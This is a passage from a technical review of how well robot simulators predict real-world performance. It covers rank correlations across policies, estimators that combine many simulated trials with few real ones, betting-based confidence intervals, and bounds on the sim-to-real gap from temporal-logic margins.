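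For four of the tasks, the researchers compared real scores with scores on CortexBench, a benchmark of 17 simulated tasks, and with scores in their own simulation. They had built their simulation to match the real robots, objects and camera positions, and gave the policies as many demonstrations as in reality. The SRCC was −0.475 for CortexBench and 0.895 for their own simulation.

The contrast is a strong argument for matching the simulation to the real set-up, but both numbers reflect differences between tasks as well as between representations. Each point in the calculation was one representation on one task, so the SRCC depends partly on whether the simulation reproduces which tasks are harder. Reaching for a position was easy in reality, with success rates of 80% to 100%, while pushing a cube earned scores of only 34% to 46%. A simulation can get a high SRCC largely by reproducing that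 difference. Within any single task, the success rates in the study's main table give correlations of only 0.66 to 0.79.

Even those correlations are fragile, because each is computed from only five points. The main table lists a real-world cube-pushing score of 46% for a representation called MVP, but the appendix lists 30%. With the appendix figures, the correlation for that task drops from about 0.7 to about −0.4.

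The negative SRCC does not show that CortexBench ranks the representations backwards, because pooling tasks can produce a negative correlation when simulation misrepresents how hard a task is. For example, all five representations scored 100% on CortexBench's drawer-opening task, which uses a different robot arm, but their real success rates ranged from 27% to 67%. The correlation between each representation's average on CortexBench and its average in reality is about 0.6.

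The 0.895 also applies only to ways of making a policy, not to finished policies, because the policies tested in simulation had learned from simulated demonstrations and those tested in reality from real ones. When Silwal and colleagues put the five simulation-trained policies on the real arm, all of them failed every attempt to pick up a bottle, though they had succeeded 70% to 87% of the time in simulation. A team could have relied on the matched simulation to choose a visual network, but not to approve a controller for use.

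Navigation was the exception. The team trained each navigation policy at large scale in simulation, then ran it in a real apartment not used in training. The best policy succeeded in 60% of simulated episodes and nine of ten real ones.

### Simulators rebuilt from video

SIMPLER placed a photograph of the real laboratory behind the simulated objects. This works only if the camera stays still, but many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm. Two studies from late 2025 handle the moving camera with *Gaussian splatting*, which turns a video of a scene into a cloud of small coloured patches that a computer can draw from any angle.

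*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, from November 2025, simulates objects that bend. It models a plush sloth or a rope as a mesh of weights connected by springs, and sets the springs' stiffness from a video of a person handling the object. The study tested four types of policy, all trained only on real demonstrations, and saved several versions (*checkpoints*) of each during training. The baseline was IsaacLab, a general-purpose robot simulator, with the rope modeled as a chain of jointed segments.

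| Task | Checkpoints | Real trials of each | SRCC | MMRV | SRCC in IsaacLab |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Packing the sloth into a box | 16 | 20 | 0.944 | 0.076 | none |
| Threading a rope through a clip | 15 | 27 | 0.901 | 0.174 | 0.237 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 12 | 16 | 0.915 | 0.108 | 0.649 |

IsaacLab has no figure for the toy sloth because the researchers could not get it to simulate a stable grasp. The new simulator did far better than IsaacLab on the other two tasks. Appearance mattered as well as physics. The SRCC for the T-shaped block fell from 0.915 to 0.529 when the researchers did not correct for the colour difference between the phone's scan of the scene and the robot's camera images.

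The rope task also shows that MMRV can favour a simulator with a much weaker rank correlation. IsaacLab's MMRV there was 0.270, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.343 of the new simulator without colour correction, even though their SRCCs were 0.237 and 0.714 respectively. The study attributes IsaacLab's lower MMRV to its consistently low success rates, which produce fewer ranking violations. This is because when two policies tie in simulation, the formula counts only the one that performs worse in the real world as misplaced. In the four-policy example, a simulator in which every policy always failed would get an MMRV of 0.26, while one that reversed the real order would get 0.49. MMRV is hard to interpret without the spread of real scores. If all the policies' real scores are within five percentage points of each other, no simulator can have an MMRV above 0.05.

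A high SRCC does not guarantee agreement on individual runs, either. The researchers replayed the commands from real runs in their simulator and checked whether each had the same outcome. Packing the sloth had the highest SRCC of the three tasks but the lowest agreement, at 79% of runs, against 87% for the rope and 91% for the block. Of the 143 packing runs that succeeded in the replay, 37 had failed in reality. (A replay is open-loop, so this tests the physics and not how the policy would have reacted.)

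In *PolaRiS* (December 2025), Jain, Zhang and colleagues applied a similar method to rigid objects. Their main text names four VLA policies, three of them from the π0 family, and an appendix lists a fifth, another version of π0. They rebuilt six real scenes at two universities in simulation, ran each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its simulated copy, and scored partial progress as well as success. The SRCC averaged 0.9 over the six scenes, and the lowest was 0.81. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with results from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots.

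One baseline was LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that developers of VLA policies often use. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, although their real performance ranged from poor to good, so LIBERO could not separate the good policies from the poor ones. Habitat's success scores had the same problem. A world model, which predicts the camera images that follow each action, also misranked the policies, with an MMRV of 0.22.

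Unlike SIMPLER and the soft-body study, PolaRiS changes the policies before testing them in simulation. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned each one for 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real data and 10% simulated demonstrations. The simulated demonstrations came from 15 other scenes, so they taught the policies what simulated images look like but not how to do the test tasks. Without this step, the correlation between simulated and real scores was too low to rank the policies accurately. But the simulated score then belongs to a modified policy. Unless customers will get that version, someone has to check that the fine-tuning did not change how the policy behaves.

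In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested PolaRiS without the fine-tuning on seven tasks of their own. The SRCC averaged about 0.31, against 0.911 for their own simulator, and was negative on two tasks. They were promoting a competing simulator and left out a step that PolaRiS's developers consider essential, so this isn't a fair test of the full method. It does show that PolaRiS's 0.9 SRCC depends on the fine-tuning, so a buyer who tests an unmodified policy in PolaRiS should not expect a correlation that high.

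### What makes a correlation too high

The most common weakness in these studies is the small number of policies. With four policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would get a Spearman correlation of 0.80 or better one time in six. By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the SRCC of 0.97 in the four-policy example runs from about 0.10 to above 0.99. Running the same policies more times does not solve this, because it makes each point more precise but adds no new points. Adding scenes helps only partly. If one policy is the best in nearly every scene, as a newer model may be, a simulator that ranks it first in six scenes has made much the same correct prediction six times.

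In an extreme case from SimFoundry, three policies for throwing away a cup succeeded 20%, 48% and 0% of the time in reality and 0%, 4% and 0% in simulation, yet the SRCC is 0.910. Ranawaka and colleagues give 25 runs per policy as their protocol, which would make 4% a single success. If that run had failed, all the simulated scores would have been zero and the correlation would have been undefined. On another task, stacking dishes, the policies succeeded 100%, 100% and 40% of the time in reality and 34%, 64% and 0% in simulation. The MMRV is a perfect 0, but the bias is −47 points. Readers can see these problems only because the paper prints every pair of scores, which more papers should do.

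A wide spread of ability also raises the correlation. If we add a fifth policy to the example that always fails in both simulation and reality, the SRCC rises from 0.97 to 0.98, Spearman's correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and the MMRV falls from 0.025 to 0.020, although the simulator has not changed. If we instead remove the best and worst of the original four, only B and C remain, and the simulator ranks them in the wrong order. Whether a wide spread is a flaw depends on the decision. A team that wants to catch broken versions before they reach a robot should include some in the comparison. But if it has already narrowed its choice to three good candidates, it needs the correlation among good candidates, which is usually lower and which few studies report.

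Counting checkpoints of one model as separate policies creates both problems. The 12 to 16 points per task in the soft-body study come from just four types of policy, and training moves each type from poor to good both in simulation and in reality. This is the right evidence for choosing a checkpoint. For example, the diffusion policy for packing the sloth peaked after 5,000 training steps and was much worse by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot, so a developer could have used the simulator to decide when to stop training. The evidence is weaker for choosing between types. The study reports that for some combinations, such as SmolVLA on the sloth and ACT on the rope, the simulated curve had the right shape but was too high or too low. If the simulator underrates one type and overrates another, a developer could use it to find the best checkpoint of each type and still choose the wrong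 type.

Finally, measured agreement can be too high when researchers tune a simulator on the same pairs they use to judge it. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using nine models, then reported the SRCC for those nine. If the settings had had no predictive value and been unrelated to one another, the best would still typically have had an SRCC of about 0.64. The tuned values of 0.844 and 0.875 are well above that, and the settings were closely related, so luck probably explains some of the improvement but is unlikely to explain all of it. Jain and colleagues' results may be inflated in a similar way, since they used the correlation with real scores to study how much fine-tuning works best, and found that too much weakens the correlation.

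The remedy is to keep some policies out of the tuning. With nine policies, a team can choose the settings using eight, predict the real score of the ninth, and repeat until each has been left out once. This needs no extra real trials, and in Habitat's case the added simulated runs would have taken minutes.

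## Estimating real performance from many simulated and few real trials

Correlation across policies helps a developer choose among several robots, but a buyer usually wants to know how often one particular robot will succeed. Simulated trials alone cannot establish that success rate because the simulator's error for that robot is unknown, and there are usually too few real trials to estimate the rate precisely. Methods that combine the two remove the simulator's average error and, if the simulator is good enough, give a smaller margin of error than the real trials alone.

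### Correcting a simulated average

Suppose a team tests a delivery robot in 50 paired trials. The robot completes 45 of the simulated deliveries (90%) and 38 of the real ones (76%). The team also simulates 1,000 more deliveries from the same distribution, and the robot completes 86% of them. The basic correction adds the average real-minus-simulated difference over the pairs to the average from the larger simulated set, which gives 86 + (76 − 90) = 72%.

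The result is lower than the 76% the team saw on the real robot. In simulation, the robot did four points better on the 50 paired deliveries than on the other 1,000, so those 50 were probably easier than average. The correction lowers the estimate to account for that.

Write $Y_i$ and $F_i$ for the real and simulated scores in pair $i$ of $n$, and $F'_j$ for the score in extra simulation $j$ of $N$. The estimate is

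$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F'_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i)$$

Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey researchers already knew the formula as the difference estimator.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, because the simulated scores cancel on average: $\mathbb{E}[F]+\mathbb{E}[Y]-\mathbb{E}[F]=\mathbb{E}[Y]$. But a single estimate can still be far from the truth. If $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between paired scores, the variance is

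$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_F^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_F^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F}{n}$$

More simulation shrinks only the first term. For the correction to help, the second term must be smaller than $\sigma_Y^2/n$, the variance of the estimate from the real trials alone. If simulated and real results have equal standard deviations, the second term is $2(1-\rho)\sigma_Y^2/n$, so the correction helps only when the correlation $\rho$ is above 0.5. A simulator that decided each result by tossing a coin would leave the estimate unbiased but could double its variance compared with using the real trials alone.

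Existing simulators can fall below that threshold. In the 50 SceneRig pairs for the π0.5 policy, the simulated and real outcomes had a correlation of only 0.38. They disagreed 14 times, so their differences have a variance of 0.28, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes alone. The basic correction would therefore have made the margin of error about 12% wider.

### Giving the simulator less weight

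The method of *control variates* avoids this problem by multiplying the simulated part by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i+\lambda\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F'_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\Big)$$

A weight of 1 gives the basic correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. With abundant simulation, the variance is $(\sigma_Y^2-2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F+\lambda^2\sigma_F^2)/n$. Setting its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight, $\lambda^*=\rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_F$, and substituting that weight gives

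$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{\lambda^*})=(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}$$

The factor $1-\rho^2$ is never above 1, so with the best weight even a useless simulator does no harm.

Take 50 real trials with a standard deviation of 0.5, the value for pass-or-fail outcomes with a 50% success rate. Alone, they give a 95% half-width of $1.96\times0.5/\sqrt{50}=0.139$, or about 14 percentage points either way. With abundant simulation and equal standard deviations, the half-widths become:

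| Correlation | Basic correction | Best weight | Real trials needed for the same precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.132 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.120 | 67 |
| 0.7 | 0.107 | 0.099 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 0.062 | 0.060 | 263 |

The last column is $50/(1-\rho^2)$, which assumes the best weight. A correlation of 0.7 nearly doubles the effective number of real trials, but one of 0.3 adds the equivalent of only five. This correlation is measured across scenes for a single policy, unlike the SRCC, which is measured across policies.

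Extra simulation also has diminishing returns. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Sim2Val* that with $N$ extra simulations the factor is $1-\frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.7, 500 extra simulations make the 50 pairs worth about 90 real trials, and adding more simulations can't raise that above about 98.

Random variation between runs limits how strongly simulated results can correlate with real ones. If two real runs of the same scene correlate at only 0.5, one run of a perfect simulator will also correlate with reality at 0.5. Averaging many simulated runs of each scene raises the limit to $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$, so it is worth running the simulator more than once per scene.

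The team also has to estimate the best weight from the same scarce pairs. Mani and colleagues show that the combined estimate always improves on real data alone only when the sample is large, although the developers of one popular version had claimed this without that limit. For normally distributed scores, the correlation between simulated and real scores must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ for the estimate to improve, which is 0.14 with 50 pairs and 0.35 with ten. Using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also biases the estimate slightly and tends to make its intervals too narrow. The usual remedy is to choose the weight on one half of the pairs, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This raises the threshold to 0.21 with 50 pairs and 0.58 with ten. A team with ten pairs and an untested simulator may get a better estimate from the real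 trials alone.

### SureSim

Badithela and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm and called the method SureSim. One of their policies had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. They repeatedly drew 60 of their about 120 real objects to provide matched real and simulated trials, then added as many as 700 simulated objects. They gave partial credit in scoring.

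The correlation averaged 0.72. With all 700 extra simulations, the average full width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method saved a little over 25% of the real trials. For the second policy, a version of π0 fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved just over 20%. Nearly all of that saving came from the first 500 extra simulations. Excluding the hardest starting position left almost no correlation, and no version of SureSim then did better than the real trials alone.

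At a correlation of 0.72, the factor $1-\rho^2$ suggests a saving of about half, twice what SureSim achieved. Most of the difference is probably because SureSim gives the simulator a fixed weight of 1 and its intervals have a guarantee that holds for any number of trials and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. The $1-\rho^2$ formula has no such guarantee for small samples.

SureSim's guarantee requires the paired and extra scenes to come from the same distribution, which was not quite true in this study. The real objects were the lab's own, while the extra simulated ones came from a public library of 3D models. The researchers removed library objects that had no real counterpart. But if simulated scores were five points higher on the remaining library objects than on the lab's objects, the estimate for the lab's objects would be five points too high, however many pairs the team ran.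 Comparing the simulated scores of the two sets is an easy way to check for this.

### Sim2Val

Luo, Yang and colleagues tested control variates on driving and on a four-legged robot. For real driving, they estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle, using an internal simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated results at intersections, plus 781 extra simulated scenes. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the method cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, so the 138 pairs were as informative as 807 real trials. It also lowered the estimate from 10.6 to 9.6, because vehicles came closer in the extra scenes than in the paired ones.

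Because the correlation was so high, the number of simulations was the limiting factor. By the same formula, the 138 pairs combined with unlimited simulation would have been as informative as more than 12,000 real trials.

However, the correlation comes partly from the set-up. The nearest distance varied greatly between scenes, with a standard deviation of about 12, larger than its average. A simulator that starts from a recording of the same drive will reproduce much of that variation by putting the other cars where they were. The result is good evidence that simulation can save trials when the claim is about average spacing, but much weaker evidence about near misses, which hardly affect an average. Luo, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only averages.

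A second driving test was run entirely in simulation. Open-loop results stood in for the simulator, and closed-loop simulation, which takes more compute, stood in for reality. In scenes near long vehicles, 350 pairs of open-loop and closed-loop results matched the precision of 715 closed-loop runs alone.

Simulation barely improved the estimate for the four-legged robot because the simulator predicted real performance poorly. The researchers measured how closely the robot followed commanded velocities in 200 real two-second runs, paired each with a simulated run, and added 400 more simulated runs. The correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and they calculate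 that 145 pairs would then give as precise an estimate as 200 real runs alone. But the 50 training pairs cannot also be used in the estimate, so the method needs 195 real runs in total, only five fewer. The trained model may also owe much of its accuracy to the commanded velocity rather than to the simulator.

The two research groups also disagree about how far to trust the intervals. Sim2Val estimates its variance from the pairs and treats that estimate as correct, which is risky with few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested the method by using one simulator as reality and another as the simulation, which let them compare the intervals with a nearly exact answer. They found signs that Sim2Val's intervals missed the true value more often as they added simulations. They were promoting a rival method, but their theoretical objection is sound. A team with a few dozen pairs should prefer an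 interval with a small-sample guarantee.

### Betting on each real outcome

The usual 95% interval is valid only if the team fixes the number of trials in advance. If engineers check the interval after every run and stop when they like it, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Chen and Weng's betting method allows them to check whenever they want. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) describes the method briefly, and the later *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) gives a fuller account with robot experiments.

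It needs no pairs. Instead, the team has a *bank* of simulators, each of which supplies only the average $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ of its scores. The procedure has six steps:

1. For every candidate value $\mu_0$ of the true average score, give an imaginary gambler one dollar to bet that this value is wrong.
2. Average the simulators' predictions, weighted by trust, to get an expected score $m$ and a variance $v$. All simulators start with equal trust.
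3. Set each gambler's stake before the next real trial: $\lambda(\mu_0)=\dfrac{m-\mu_0}{v+(m-\mu_0)^2}$, limited so that no gambler can go broke.
4. Run the real trial, observe the score $y$ and multiply each gambler's wealth by $1+\lambda(\mu_0)(y-\mu_0)$.
5. Rule out every candidate whose gambler has ever reached 20 dollars. The interval runs from the lowest remaining candidate to the highest.
6. Increase the trust in simulators that predicted the real scores well so far, and return to step 2.

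Suppose the simulators predict an 80% success rate, with a variance of 0.16. The gambler betting against 50% stakes $0.3/(0.16+0.09)=1.2$. Each success multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.6, and each failure by 0.4. If the prediction stayed the same, 16 successes and 4 failures would turn one dollar into about 47, and the team could rule out 50%.

If the true rate were 50%, the bet would be fair, because the average multiplier would be $0.5\times1.6+0.5\times0.4=1$. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1-in-20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars. The procedure therefore has at most a 5% chance of ruling out the true value, no matter when the team checks the results or stops the trials.

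The simulators affect only the stakes, so a bad bank of simulators makes the interval wider but not invalid. If the simulators had predicted 30%, the same gambler would have bet on failures and lost nearly everything over those 20 trials, and 50% would have stayed in the interval.

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Chen, Mahboob and Weng (2026) had earlier used similar bets to weight the real results, but their method gives a single estimate with no interval. They tested it on the positioning accuracy of a real robot arm, using invented probability distributions in place of simulators. Most banks of distributions gave better estimates than a plain average, especially in later trials, but a badly mismatched bank did not.

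Chen and Weng tested the interval method on synthetic data, on a Unitree G1 humanoid following joystick commands, and on recorded results from a mobile arm and a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum. Their intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine baselines. The reduction was 32% with at most 30 trials and 10% with at most ten. The methods they compared range from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible scores, to a betting method that sets its stakes using earlier real results. The average excludes SureSim, which they could apply only to the humanoid, and the ordinary t-test, which sometimes gave narrower intervals but has no comparable guarantee.

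The 51.6% is an average over weak and strong baselines, so a team that already uses a good method should expect a smaller gain. It also doesn't measure how much simulating the robot contributes, because many of the banks contained no robot simulator, only invented distributions with a range of averages and variances, and still did well. On the humanoid, three versions of a physics simulation and much larger banks of invented distributions performed about equally well overall, though the simulations narrowed the interval faster at the start. Much of the gain may therefore come from sizing bets well.

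Unlike pairing, betting cannot detect whether the real scenes happened to be easy, because even the ideal stake depends only on the true average and variance. For pass-or-fail trials at a 50% success rate, ideal bets would leave a typical interval half-width of about 0.17 after 50 trials, compared with 0.139 from the textbook formula. The betting interval is wider because it allows the team to stop at any time. A team with a highly correlated simulator and a fixed number of trials will usually benefit more from pairing.

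### When the corrected estimate is wrong

All these methods assume that the real trials come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds on 90% of dry days and 50% of wet ones. If a fifth of days are wet, its true success rate is 82%. Its simulator gets dry days right but predicts 85% on wet ones, for an average of 89%. If the team runs its real trials only on dry days, it will find no error to correct and will report 89%. More dry trials would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The team can avoid this by including wet days in proportion to how often they occur, or by sampling them more often and reducing their weight afterwards.

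Even correct sampling can miss rare failures. If the robot fails badly once in 200 deliveries, there is a 78% chance that 50 pairs will contain no such failure. If every real and simulated trial succeeds, all the differences are zero, so the estimate is 100% and the variance formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 50 successes in 50 trials extends down to 92.9%.

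Engineers can look for rare failures by running more trials in scenes where they expect failures, then weighting each result to correct for that selection. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes 50 real-robot episodes sampled this way, using a learned model to predict which scenes were dangerous. The weights were so unequal that, by a standard measure, the 50 episodes counted as only about 12. That measure doesn't account for the benefit of seeing more failures, but it shows how a few heavily weighted episodes can dominate the result.

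A correction also applies only to the policy that the team tested. Hickok's simulator overestimated one policy by 22 percentage points more than another, so a correction measured on either would be off by 22 points for the other. An update that exploits a flaw in the simulator is especially dangerous, because its simulated score rises and the old correction doesn't account for the increase.

Old trials can still help if the team uses them to predict the current policy's performance rather than as direct measurements of it. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson et al., 2026) trains a neural network to predict real scores from whatever data a developer has, including data from simulations, other cities and earlier versions of the policy. It then corrects the predictions with new real trials of the current policy that were not used to train the network. This reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%,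 equivalent to running about 62% more real trials. The new trials still have to come from the conditions in which the robot will work.

### Whether to run another real trial

Another real trial is worth running if it could change the decision. Suppose the buyer requires 70%, and the team's 50 pairs, with a correlation of 0.7, give a half-width of 9.9 points. If the estimate is 85%, the robot has passed and the team can stop testing. If the estimate is 72%, as in the first example, the half-width must fall to two points for the robot to pass. That would take about 1,200 pairs, so the team would probably do better to improve the robot.

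Another option is to improve the simulator. Raising the correlation from 0.7 to 0.8 helps as much as adding 21 pairs to the first 50. If the simulator's main fault is one wrong friction value, fixing it may well be cheaper than a week of trials.

The choice is harder when the team also uses the simulator to decide how the robot should act. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*. Their main example is a programme that sends HIV-testing vans to the neighbourhoods where a simulator built from two years of clinic data predicts the most new cases. The planners can trust the simulator, update it with results from the places they visit, or send some vans to places it ranks low.

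Whether such an experiment helps depends on why the simulator is wrong. One cause is that its data reflect earlier human choices. If human drivers slowed down whenever a road was slippery, a simulator built from their logs might associate low speed with skidding. Trials at randomly chosen speeds can separate the effect of speed from that of the road. Another cause is that the model cannot represent what happens, as when a simulator with only rigid objects has to predict how cloth folds. Parikh and colleagues prove that further data cannot remove this second kind of error from the model's predictions. (Paired trials can still measure its effect on the average score of the policy under test.)

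They also separate errors in situations the current policy already encounters, which ordinary use gradually corrects, from errors in situations it avoids, which ordinary use may never correct. For example, if a simulator wrongly predicts that a delivery robot will tip over on a ramp, the robot will always take the long way round, and its logs will never contain evidence that the ramp is safe. In the HIV example, only deliberate exploration reached the region with poor data. In a second example, about stocking vending machines, early experiments beat passive updating only if the planner would use the results for long enough to recover the cost of the experiments.

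Parikh and colleagues recommend using the simulator to choose which experiments to run. Experiments are most useful where a small error would most change the policy's predicted value, which is not necessarily where the simulator is most uncertain. If every explanation that fits the existing data leads to the same policy, another experiment would use resources without improving the choice of policy.

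Both case studies are themselves simulations, and the theory assumes a limited number of distinct situations. It also measures the harm from an experiment as lost reward. For a robot near people, the harm could include an injury, so a team testing the ramp should start with the area closed off and someone ready to stop the robot.

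## Bounding how far reality can depart from the simulation

A precise interval for a robot's average performance may not show whether the robot is safe. Suppose a warehouse robot drives past a pillar 20 times, clearing it by a metre in 19 runs and hitting it in the other. Its average clearance is 95 cm. A robot that always clears the pillar by 50 cm has a lower average clearance but never hits it.

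A policy can also maintain its average success when moved from simulation to hardware but become less safe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation research, warns that a policy may still place objects accurately but exceed its force limits, or avoid collisions but lose the room it needs to recover from a mistake.

Even some formal safety certificates cover only averages. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, certify a policy trained in simulation before it acts in the real world. They use recordings of an older, safe policy and give more weight to the recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often. A bad simulator does not invalidate the certificate. But the certificate limits only the expected cost, so a policy that causes serious accidents can pass if they are rare enough. All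 tests so far used simulated benchmarks.

To make a claim about nearly every run, we also need to know how much margin the simulated run had and how far the real run might differ from the simulated one.

### Requirements with a margin

*Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") requires an inequality to hold throughout a time window, and $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually") requires it to hold at some moment in the window.

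Suppose a round robot with a radius of 0.4 m has four seconds to drive past a pillar and come within a metre of a drop-off point. Write $d(t)$ for the distance from the robot's centre to the pillar's surface and $g(t)$ for its distance from the drop-off point, both in metres. The requirement is

$$\varphi=\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}\big(d(t)\ge 0.4\big)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[0,4]}\big(g(t)\le 1\big)$$

The *robustness margin* is a signed number saying by how much a run satisfied or broke the requirement. "Always" takes the smallest value in the window, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" ($\wedge$) takes the smaller of its two parts. Here is an invented run:

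| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $d$ | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $d-0.4$ | 1.6 | 0.9 | **0.5** | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $g$ | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| $1-g$ | −3.2 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −0.3 | **0.7** |

The "always" part has a margin of 0.5 m and the "eventually" part 0.7 m, so the margin for the whole run is 0.5 m, which is the robot's clearance from the pillar. (A real check would take readings more than once a second, since the robot could come closer between them.)

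Some researchers use "robustness measure" more loosely, for any score whose sign shows whether a requirement was met. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) required a robot to turn in a prescribed direction whenever it was about to come too close to a moving obstacle. A run that broke this rule scored −1, and any other run scored points for getting the robot near its goal quickly. This score shows whether the robot broke the rule, but not how close it came to breaking it. To be compared with a simulator's error, a score must be a margin in the same physical units.

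### The largest difference in N trials

A team can measure that error by running paired trials and recording, for each pair, the greatest distance between the real and simulated robots at the same moment. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) gives a rule for turning such measurements into a bound. The paper applies the rule to single steps of a robot's movement, but the arithmetic is the same for whole runs.

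The team draws $N$ independent trials at random and uses the largest difference between simulation and reality as the bound. With confidence of at least $1-(1-e)^N$, a new trial drawn in the same way has probability at most $e$ of exceeding this bound. To see why, let $q$ be the difference that a fraction $e$ of all possible trials exceed. The bound is too small only if all $N$ trials fall below $q$, which has probability $(1-e)^N$.

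For $e=0.05$ and 59 trials, $0.95^{59}\approx0.049$. We can therefore be about 95% confident that, in at least 95% of new trials, the difference will be no larger than the largest of the 59 observed. Raising that share to 99% with the same confidence takes 299 trials.

Coverage is the share of future trials that stay within the bound, while confidence accounts for the possibility that the 59 trials were unusually mild. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction, a related method that gives a weaker guarantee from fewer trials. The largest of 19 differences has a 95% chance of covering the next trial, but that figure is an average over all possible sets of 19, including unusually mild ones. The stronger guarantee is better for a team that will measure the bound once and rely on it for years.

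Now suppose the bound is 0.3 m, so the real robot is never more than 0.3 m from its simulated position. At every moment, its distance from a fixed pillar is then within 0.3 m of the simulated distance, so the smallest distances also differ by at most 0.3 m. If the simulated robot clears the pillar by 0.5 m, the real one clears it by at least 0.2 m. If the simulated clearance is only 0.2 m, the real robot might clear the pillar by 0.5 m or hit it. The bound can also confirm a failure. If the simulated robot never gets within 1.3 m of the drop-off point, the real one can't get within the required metre. Runs between these extremes remain undecided.

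If the obstacle is a person, the bound must also cover the difference between how real and simulated people move.

The chances of failure add up as well. Qin and colleagues prove that if 95% of simulated runs have a clearance of at least 0.5 m, and 95% of pairs differ by at most 0.3 m, then at least 90% of real runs have a clearance of at least 0.2 m.

Bounds of this kind are often too large to be useful. Qin and colleagues compared two controllers for a simple simulated car that had to stay inside a series of zones. With one controller, the margin was at least 0.30 in 95% of runs. The paths under the two controllers differed by at most 0.71, also in 95% of runs. Subtracting this difference from the first margin gave a guaranteed margin of only −0.41 for the other controller, which was too low to show that it met the requirement. Its measured margin was 0.11, so it did meet the requirement.

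### Verification in a widened simulator

A bound on whole runs, like a corrected average, applies only to the controller that the team tested. Akella and colleagues avoided this problem by bounding the gap between simulation and reality over single steps under random commands. They tested a small wheeled robot at the Robotarium, a remotely operated test bed at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a *unicycle*, a point that moves forwards or backwards and turns.

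For each measurement, they sent the real robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its state one model step later with the model's prediction. A step lasted 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robot and 0.1 seconds for the legged one. The largest of 600 differences for the wheeled robot was 0.198, so with 95% confidence the difference is no larger than that on at least 99.5% of such steps. The bound held when they extended the sample to 2,400 steps. For the legged robot they took 100 measurements, enough to cover 97% of steps with the same confidence.

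The 0.198 has no single unit, because it combines position in metres with heading in radians. At top speed the modelled robot moves less than 7 mm per step, so most of the 0.198 is probably heading error.

They then widened the simulator by adding a random disturbance, no larger than the bound, to the robot's state at every step. The wheeled robot's controller had to reach a goal in random layouts with ten fixed obstacles and three other moving robots. The team scored each run, giving −1 for a crash, and applied the same rule to the lowest score. If 300 random runs contain no crash, the crash rate in the widened simulator is below 1%, with 95% confidence. The team tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot, which made it more likely that a poor set would pass by luck, but 20,000 further simulated runs supported the result for the final controllers.

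On hardware, the wheeled robot completed all 40 randomized runs and the legged robot completed all 10, with no further tuning. These results are good evidence that the procedure can produce a working controller, but weaker evidence about rare failures, because the 95% intervals for the true success rates extend down to 91% for the wheeled robot and 69% for the legged robot.

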